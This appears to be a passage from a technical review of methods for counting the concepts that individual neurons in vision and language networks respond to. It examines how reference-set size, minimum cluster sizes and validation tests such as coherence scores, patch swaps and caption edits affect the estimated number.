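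The evidence on whether depth affects the number of concepts is mixed. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that the number of features may be very high in a late layer, because it represents complex concepts. Gupta and Kumar report a higher index in layer4, but this doesn't establish a higher K, because the kind of concept may have changed rather than the number. They describe the top neurons in layer3 as responding to textures and simple patterns such as fur or latticework, and those in layer4 as responding to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings.

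Bağcı and colleagues list settings that allow a more direct comparison between layers, although they don't present them that way. In DINOv2-B/14, with n = 400,000 and a minimum of 1,000 tokens for both layers, the average K was 8.01 in layer 10 and 8 in layer 12. In the Gemma model, where both layers also had identical settings, it was 26.56 in layer 13 and 25.66 in layer 16. K hardly changes with depth, at least over these short distances.

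### Groups too small to count

Every method has a minimum cluster size, which varies widely as a share of the reference set. O'Mahony and colleagues' five-image rule amounts to 5 percent of the set, while DUNE's minimum is 1.7 percent in the smaller DINOv2 run and 0.25 percent in the larger one. Of these three, only the larger DUNE run could therefore form a cluster for a concept that supplies 1 percent of a neuron's strongest responses.

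Gupta and Kumar set no minimum, but a search with 50 patches has one in practice, because a concept with 1 percent of the responses would supply half a patch on average.

### Concepts that the sample misses

This last effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a concept supplies a share p of a neuron's strong activations, and that the reference set is a random sample of n of them. The probability that the concept is missing altogether is

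$$(1-p)^n .$$

A concept with a 3 percent share has about a 22 percent chance of being missed in a sample of 50 patches and a 5 percent chance in a sample of 100. In a layer with many such concepts, a study with 50 patches would miss more than a fifth of them.

But a single image is rarely enough to form a cluster. If a cluster needs five images, the reference set includes enough images of the same concept only 18 percent of the time with n = 100, and 2 percent of the time with n = 50. It would need about 300 images to have a 95 percent chance of including at least five of that concept.

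These losses add up when a neuron's concepts differ in size. Suppose a neuron responds to seven concepts, which supply 40, 25, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 2 percent of its strong activations, and the clustering makes no mistakes. With a minimum of five images, a study would find an average of 3.6 concepts with n = 50 and 4.8 with n = 100. With n = 60,000 and a minimum of 1,000 tokens, it would find all seven, because even the rarest supplies about 1,200 tokens. Two careful studies of the same neuron could therefore report four and seven concepts, and both counts would be correct for their own reference sets.

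The number of separate images can also be smaller than n. Gupta and Kumar select the strongest positions over all images, so several can come from the same image. Neighboring positions have overlapping patches, which add little new information. If each image supplied two patches, the 50 patches would come from 25 images, and the chance of missing a concept with a 3 percent share would rise from 22 to 47 percent. The overlapping patches would also make clusters look tighter than they are.

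Clustering can't find a concept that is missing from the data, whatever the value of n. Gupta and Kumar used Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small images, and enlarged the images to the size that ResNet-50 expects. Dreyer and colleagues used the ImageNet test set, which covers 1,000 classes. A neuron could easily respond to a concept that appears in the ImageNet test set but not in Tiny-ImageNet.

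Gupta and Kumar tested how much n matters by ranking the neurons again with fewer patches. The correlation with the 50-patch ranking was about 0.21 with 10 patches, 0.41 with 30, and 0.42 with 40. If the 40 patches were the strongest of the 50, leaving out the ten weakest was enough to reorder most of the layer. Gupta and Kumar call the rankings robust in the text, but acknowledge in the caption to the same result that they remain sensitive to n.

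Some of this instability may come from the 20 random null values behind each score. Repeating the 50-patch ranking with new random values would show how much. The correlations are also for the index, not K. But K is chosen from the same patches using the silhouette score, and small differences can change which K scores highest, so K is probably not much more stable.

### Concepts that activate the neuron only moderately

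The calculation above assumes the reference set is a random sample of strong activations, but most studies use only the strongest ones. A concept that activates the neuron less strongly can then be missing from the set, no matter how common it is.

Suppose that a collection contains 10,000 images of dogs and 10,000 of wheels. A neuron's activations average 10 on the dogs and 7 on the wheels, both with a standard deviation of 1. The 100 images that activate the neuron most all score above about 12.3, which a wheel almost never reaches, so they are all dogs. The first wheel appears at around rank 2,400, and n has to reach about 7,600 before the top n images include 100 wheels. The neuron responds clearly to both concepts, but a study with n = 100 would classify it as monosemantic.

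Collecting more data makes this worse if n stays the same. With ten times as many images, the 100 strongest activate the neuron even more, and the wheels fall even further below the cutoff. The important quantity is the share of all activations that the reference set covers. Dreyer and colleagues' 100 images are the top 0.1 percent of the ImageNet test set, while DUNE's two DINOv2 runs use the top 2 and 16 percent of sampled tokens.

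Kopf and colleagues reduce the problem by spreading their sample across the top 1 percent of excerpts. They divide these into 1,000 narrow bands by activation and take one excerpt from each, so the strongest excerpts don't fill the sample. A concept with a 3 percent share of that range would supply about 30 excerpts. PRISM's sample is therefore very unlikely to miss the concept, although it may not get its own cluster with K = 5.

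Moderate activations can't explain the high counts in the Gemma model. Bağcı and colleagues limited each language-model run to about two billion tokens. If they searched all two billion, the 100,000 in the reference set are the top 0.005 percent by activation, by far the narrowest range of any DUNE run in the table.

### Which comparisons hold up

The two ResNet-50 studies look like the most comparable pair, since both cover 2,048 neurons at the end of the same type of network and use CLIP embeddings. It may be roughly right to combine them and conclude that a few hundred of the layer's neurons have more than one concept, usually two or three. However, Dreyer and colleagues cite a 2021 retraining of ResNet as the source of their weights, while Gupta and Kumar describe theirs only as a standard pretrained ResNet-50. If the weights differ, neuron 1680 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron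 1680 in the other, so nobody can check the counts neuron by neuron.

Comparing either study with DUNE is much less reliable. Dreyer and colleagues counted neurons with an unusually large gain from splitting, which were a few hundred of 2,048, or perhaps 15 percent. Bağcı and colleagues counted every neuron in which HDBSCAN found more than one cluster, which came to 673 of 768, or 88 percent. Because the criteria differ, these percentages don't show that DINOv2 is six times as polysemantic.

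DUNE's averages for different networks aren't directly comparable either, because Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the settings to bring most of the vision models close to eight clusters per neuron. The settings are therefore more informative than the averages. With n = 400,000 and a minimum of 1,000, DINOv2-S/14 averaged 8.1 clusters and DINOv2-B/14 averaged 8, although the layer in DINOv2-S/14 is only half as wide. The still wider DINOv2-L/14 averaged 7.9 only after the minimum was lowered to 500, so it would presumably have averaged fewer with the usual 1,000. Width may therefore matter less than the pigeonhole argument implies, at least within this family of networks.

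One difference between networks does look real. A transformer of the same size as DINOv2-B/14, but trained on labeled images, averaged 7.49 clusters with 100,000 tokens. DINOv2-B/14 averaged 3.96 with 60,000 tokens and 8 with 400,000. If that average rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, it would be about five at 100,000, so the network trained on labels seems to have about 1.5 times as many clusters. Training on labels may produce more concepts per neuron, or it may pull images of each class into tighter groups, which HDBSCAN finds more easily.

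The gap between the Gemma model and DINOv2 is harder to interpret. The minimum cluster size is 0.25 percent of the reference set in both the Gemma run and the larger DINOv2 run, and the Gemma run used excess of mass, which usually gives fewer clusters than leaf selection. Even so, the Gemma neurons have about three times as many clusters. They may respond to more concepts, but text also contains passages that are almost word-for-word repeats, and photographs rarely repeat so closely. One of neuron 139's subunits responds to the nearly identical first lines of scripts, and one of neuron 543's responds to copyright notices. Repeated phrases should produce nearly identical contribution vectors, and HDBSCAN readily treats each dense group as a cluster, so some of the 25 clusters may be stock phrases.

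## How can the chosen number be checked?

The easiest check is to measure how similar the images in each cluster are, but this cannot validate K on its own because smaller clusters tend to be more uniform. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs, and its reference set contains three equally common breeds. If the average cosine similarity between images is 0.80 within a breed and 0.65 across breeds, a single cluster scores 0.70 and three clusters score 0.80. Dividing each breed by pose would raise the score again.

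A check on the number of clusters, K, has to detect two errors: putting several concepts in one cluster and splitting one concept across several clusters. Most published checks can detect only the first.

### Judges, coherence and prediction

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, where it split each neuron into an average of eight subunits. They compared the subunits with the original neurons and with sparse autoencoders, which also had eight features per original neuron. All the scores come from ImageNet's validation images, which were not used to form the subunits.

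The three scores are the same ones used to compare HDBSCAN with k-means. For the ranking, the three vision-language judges compared two units from different methods at a time, using the nine images that activated each unit most. Each judge chose the more coherent set, and the majority choice won. The coherence score (C-Score) is the average similarity among a unit's top 100 images, with more weight on the strongest. The prediction score (SIM@1) is the correlation, as a percentage, between a unit's actual activation and the activation predicted from one concept.

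| Units | Comparisons won | C-Score | SIM@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 43% | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 56% | 51.6 | 33.0 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 57% | 56.9 | 31.8 |
| DUNE subunits | 67% | 64.9 | 34.1 |

This is good evidence that splitting the neurons helped, but it does little to show whether eight was the right average, because every method in the table except the original neurons had about eight units per neuron. The judges also compared unrelated units, so they could not notice when two subunits of one neuron showed the same thing. In a published example, they preferred a set of nine dogs of various breeds, but they would presumably have chosen a set of nine beagles just as readily.

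The C-Score has the problem from the dog example, though its fixed number of images limits the problem somewhat. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so at most 50 of the top 100 images for a single-breed subunit could be of that breed.

SIM@1 is a better check on K. For the neuron with 60 images of dogs, 25 of text and 15 of wheels, if all three concepts are rare among the test images, the label "dog" predicts the first subunit perfectly with K = 2, but "text" has a correlation of only about 0.79 with the subunit that responds to text and wheels. The average rises from 0.90 with K = 2 to 1 with K = 3, and stays there if K = 4 divides the dogs in two. In this idealized case, the right K is the smallest one after which the score stops rising.

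Although DUNE's score was still rising at about 11 subunits per neuron, adding units doesn't always improve prediction. The Archetypal autoencoder's SIM@1 fell from 40.4 with four features per neuron to 33.0 with eight and 26.1 with 16, and the three other autoencoders tested also got worse. DUNE predicted worse than all four autoencoders with about four subunits per neuron, and better than all of them with about 11. This suggests that an average of four was too low for DUNE, though Bağcı and colleagues used a smaller reference set for that run, and an autoencoder learns new features at each size instead of dividing the old ones further.

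Results from other networks show why coherence needs a second measure. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, DUNE made about 7.6 subunits per neuron and raised the C-Score from 9.9 to 32.7, but SIM@1 rose only from 18.2 to 18.5. The top images of each subunit were much more alike, but a single concept predicted the subunit's activation hardly any better than before.

The results for the Gemma language model are weaker still on one test. A judge model saw four passages that activated a unit and one that did not, and had to find the odd one out, so guessing would give 20 percent. It scored 20.3 percent for the original neurons and 20.8 percent for DUNE's subunits, which numbered more than 25 per neuron. The score for the subunits rose to 38.3 percent when all four passages had to activate the subunit above 75 percent of its maximum. The passages that activate a subunit most strongly therefore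 share something that the weaker ones mostly lack, so a cluster can look like a concept when judged by its strongest activations without describing what the subunit usually responds to.

### Swapping patches between images

Coherence and prediction are both observational. Gupta and Kumar intervened on the images instead, using ten layer4 neurons with a high Polysemanticity Index. In each image, they found the patch that activated the neuron most, replaced it, and measured the change at that position. They compared a replacement from the same cluster with four controls:

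| Change to the image | Effect on the neuron |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same cluster | Mean increase of 0.15, relative to its typical range |
| Patch from the neuron's other cluster | Significant decrease |
| Patch from an unrelated neuron | Significant decrease |
| Patch from the same cluster, placed elsewhere | Almost no change at the original position |
| Alteration to a different part of the image | No similar increase |

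The differences between the first row and the controls were statistically significant. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the neuron is tuned to the features of a particular cluster and that the clusters are causally relevant.

The decrease in the second row is odd, however, because a neuron that responds strongly to both dogs and text should stay active when text replaces a dog. Both patches come from the 50 that activate the neuron most. The decrease might mean that one cluster activates the neuron less, or that a patch of text looks out of place in the rest of a dog photograph. Either way, it is poor evidence that the neuron responds to two concepts. Placing a patch from each cluster on the same plain background would be more informative, since a neuron with two concepts should respond to both.

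The fourth row is also weaker evidence than it seems. The original patch was still there, so the activation at that location was unlikely to change much. Gupta and Kumar interpret the result as sensitivity to location, but a convolutional neuron applies the same weights at every location. To test this, they would have needed to measure the activation where they placed the new patch.

Even a better version of this experiment could not determine K from the neuron's activation alone. Suppose patches of dogs, text and wheels each activate a neuron at 10. Two types of dog might also each activate it at 10, so these activations would fit four clusters as well as three. Gupta and Kumar did not vary K in the experiment, but used the clusters they had already selected with the silhouette score.

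### Removing an object from a caption

Another way to intervene is to change the network and see how its output changes. Bağcı and colleagues did this with LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. They used 2,955 image–concept pairs from the COCO data set, covering 37 kinds of object. In each pair, the model's original caption mentioned the object.

To remove a cake from a caption, for example, they asked the model whether the image contained a cake and calculated how much each subunit supported "Yes" over "No". They then changed the subunits that most supported "Yes" and had the model write a new caption. A language model checked whether the cake was gone from the caption, and a word search counted how many of the other COCO objects in the original caption remained.

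Changing more units removes more cakes but also damages more of the caption, so both percentages matter. Bağcı and colleagues tried 45 combinations of how many units to change and how strongly. The table lists DUNE's two best settings, judged by the product of the two percentages. It also lists the best setting for the original neurons and for the Matching Pursuit autoencoder, which did best of the four autoencoders tested.

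| Units changed | Target removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| DUNE subunits with 80% of the support | 54% | 67% |
| All DUNE subunits that supported "Yes" | 69% | 56% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder features | 53% | 60% |
| Original neurons | 55% | 41% |

At about the same rate of removal, changing the subunits preserved 67 percent of the other objects, while changing the original neurons preserved 41 percent. This is probably the strongest evidence that DUNE's splits are useful for something other than describing images. If a subunit combined cakes with chairs, switching it off would tend to remove both, so the experiment can detect at least some clusters that mix concepts.

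The intervention can't detect a concept divided too finely. If DUNE had split a neuron's response to cakes into two subunits, both would support "Yes", and the procedure could switch off both, with the same result as if there were only one. The intervention is also broad. Switching off the subunits with the top 20 percent of the support removed the object from only 11 percent of captions, so the results provide little evidence about whether any single subunit corresponds to a single concept.

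Whether the caption keeps the other objects isn't a perfect measure of precision either. When Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits for cars in a street scene, the caption also lost a windshield, which seems reasonable. In another example, a train became a tractor. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with different minimum cluster sizes. If finer splits stopped improving the trade-off between removing the target object and keeping the others, that would at least suggest a sensible average number of clusters per neuron for the layer.

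### Splitting a neuron between two known classes

Labels provide a partial check on the chosen number of clusters. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues used ImageNet classes to find and split neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. They looked for neurons that contributed noticeably to the network's score for a class in at least 75 percent of that class's training images. If a neuron met this threshold for two classes, they averaged its contribution vectors for each class and counted the neuron as polysemantic if the two averages had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

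Neuron 1660 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47, just below the limit of 0.5. Hesse and colleagues checked whether this limit was sensible by comparing class names in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Nearly all pairs below the limit were unrelated in meaning, whereas two breeds of dog, for instance, would be related.

Their method replaces the neuron with one new neuron per class and a third that corrects for anything counted twice. The table gives the new neurons' activations on validation images, as a percentage of the original neuron's, averaged over all the polysemantic neurons they found in the layer:

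| Images | Neuron for class 1 | Neuron for class 2 | Correcting neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 114 | −9 | 0 |
| Class 2 | −21 | 125 | 0 |

The separation is strong, and it holds on images that the method did not use to divide the weights. This confirms that the two classes typically activate a neuron through largely different inputs, but not that any of the neurons responds to exactly two concepts, because Hesse and colleagues tested each one only on images of its own two classes. If neuron 1660 also responded to wheels, the table would not show it. The near-zero activation of the correcting neurons would not show it either, since it was measured on the same images.

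A simple extension would be to run all of ImageNet through the three new neurons. Images that strongly activated any of them but showed neither of the two known concepts would be candidates for a third. Hesse and colleagues suggest splitting repeatedly to handle more concepts, but they leave this to future work, and it would need its own stopping rule.

### Birds and cars in the same neuron

A data set can also indicate a minimum number of concepts per neuron. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) combines photographs of bird species and car models into a data set called CUBCars. It trains a classifier on this data set whose final layer has 50 neurons and links each class to five of them. Many neurons were linked to both birds and cars. Birds and cars share no obvious concept except color, and one car model comes in many colors, so each of these neurons almost certainly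 has at least two concepts.

For each neuron, the MonoQPM method takes the correctly classified training images and records how much of each image activates each neuron in the earlier layers. It reduces this record to a single number per image, chosen to separate the classes, and fits one, two, three or more bell curves to the numbers. It then chooses how many curves to keep with the BIC, the criterion X-means uses. On every architecture tested, MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars in all the mixed neurons. It used the class labels but no information about which classes were birds.

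This is the closest to a test with a known K, but it only tests a lower bound. A method that always used K = 2 could pass, and so could one that divided the birds into wings, beaks and feathers, as long as none of those clusters contained cars. Using a single number per image could also make a third concept hard to detect. Three concepts all a distance d apart can fall at 0, d/2 and d on a line, or two of them can fall on the same point, depending on the line's direction.

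Norrenbrock and colleagues also varied the number of concepts and measured the effect on the classifier, a rarer and more useful check. They grouped the classes by how the network represents them, then adjusted which classes each neuron could support. They evaluated the result with conformal prediction, a technique that gives each image a set of possible labels and guarantees that the sets include the right label at a chosen rate. A better classifier needs smaller sets. For a ResNet-50 trained on CUBCars, their measures of the plausibility assigned to wrong labels had a distinct local minimum at an average of two concepts per neuron.

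Unlike coherence, this score can get worse when K is too high. To see why, suppose a neuron supports three kinds of gull and two trucks, and the image shows a western gull.

- With one concept, the neuron also makes both trucks more plausible, so they may enter the set of labels.
- With two concepts, it supports only the gulls.
- With five, it supports only the class that the network already considers most likely. If that is the wrong gull, the western gull loses its support, and the set has to grow to include it.

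This approach also gives a practical way to decide whether facets count as separate concepts. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to black and to brown. They would split it if that improved the network's predictions, even though a person might call both colors "dark".

The minimum at two has some limitations. It is an average over the layer, so individual neurons could have one concept or four. The grouping also puts similar classes together by design, which favors good predictions. And the classifier's neurons connect directly to its classes, so the test would be hard to apply to a neuron in the middle of an ordinary network. On ImageNet, MonoQPM reduced the average set size to 66 percent of the original, with 88 percent of the sets containing the right label. That shows the splits are useful beyond birds and cars, but there is no known number of concepts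 to compare them with.

No published study seems to have constructed neurons that respond to a known number of concepts. One way to do this would be to add together the incoming weights of three neurons that each appear to respond to one concept, then check whether a method finds three concepts in the combined neuron. Scaling the three sets of weights differently would make one concept dominate the reference set, which would show how rare a concept can become before the method misses it. However, the original neurons might not be monosemantic. Small networks trained on artificial features avoid this problem because the researcher knows every feature, but a method that works on them might not work on a network trained on photographs.

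### What people could be asked

The human studies described earlier also test whether clusters make sense rather than how many there should be. The eight participants in O'Mahony and colleagues' study confirmed that the image sets they saw had recognizable themes. The person who labeled clusters for PRISM started from five clusters per neuron. No one in either study was asked whether two of a neuron's clusters belonged together.

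A simple study could test whether people see a neuron's clusters as different concepts. Participants would view pairs of image sets, some from two clusters of the same neuron and others made by splitting one cluster at random, and decide whether each pair showed one concept or two. If they couldn't tell the real pairs from the random splits, K would be too high for writing labels. Their answers would not show how many things the network computes, which is the difficulty with neuron 271 and its triangles.

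### Testing one more cluster

The most direct test of K would compare K clusters with K + 1 for the same neuron. A researcher would divide the images into two halves, keeping patches from the same photograph together, and form both sets of clusters using only the first half. They would then use the second half to check whether the extra cluster added anything.

An extra cluster could improve predictions of the original neuron's activation. Suppose the second half of the data has 1,000 images, of which 60 show dogs, 25 text and 15 wheels. The neuron's activation is 10 for each of these 100 images and 0 for the other 900. The researcher gives each cluster one label and predicts an activation of 10 whenever an image matches a label.

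| Labels | Variance in activation explained |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 56% |
| Dogs, text | 83% |
| Dogs, text, wheels | 100% |
| Nearby dogs, distant dogs, text, wheels | 100% |

The fourth cluster adds nothing, so K = 3. The same test would show how many labels the cutlery neuron needs. If "cutlery" predicts its activation as well as "knives", "forks" and "spoons" do together, one label is enough. If the neuron doesn't respond to spoons, two labels would predict its activation better than one. The test needs the 900 other images because without them a label as broad as "object" would predict every activation.

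DUNE's subunits sum to the original neuron, so a researcher could run a version of this test without clustering again, by adding any two subunits to merge them. If both respond to dogs, one label should predict the merged subunit about as well as it predicted either part. If they respond to two unrelated things that are rare and equally frequent in the data, the best single label would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the merged subunit.

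Intervening on the network could also test whether the extra cluster represents a separate concept. If text and wheels are separate concepts for the network, disabling whatever detects round rims should reduce the neuron's response to wheels without changing its response to text. If K = 4 has only divided the dogs into near and distant, disabling the fur detector should affect the neuron's response to both clusters.

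For clusters of contribution vectors, the researcher would have to intervene further back than the layer directly below, for example by disabling neurons two or more layers down or editing the rims out of the photographs. Setting a neuron in the layer directly below to zero changes the studied neuron's sum by exactly that neuron's contribution, $w_i a_i$, which the vectors already contain, so the result would only repeat the clustering on new images.

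The prediction and intervention tests can disagree about K. Suppose a neuron responds to dog heads facing left and right through separate pathways. The single label "dog head" would be enough to predict its responses, so the prediction test would give K = 1. An intervention could switch off either response without the other, so the intervention test would give K = 2. The researcher would still have to decide whether to count labels or pathways.

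Both tests also need more images than most studies collect. In a reference set of 100 images, a concept with a 3 percent share has only three, so each half gets one or two. In a set of 60,000 tokens, the same concept has about 900 tokens in each half, so Bağcı and colleagues' reference sets are already large enough.
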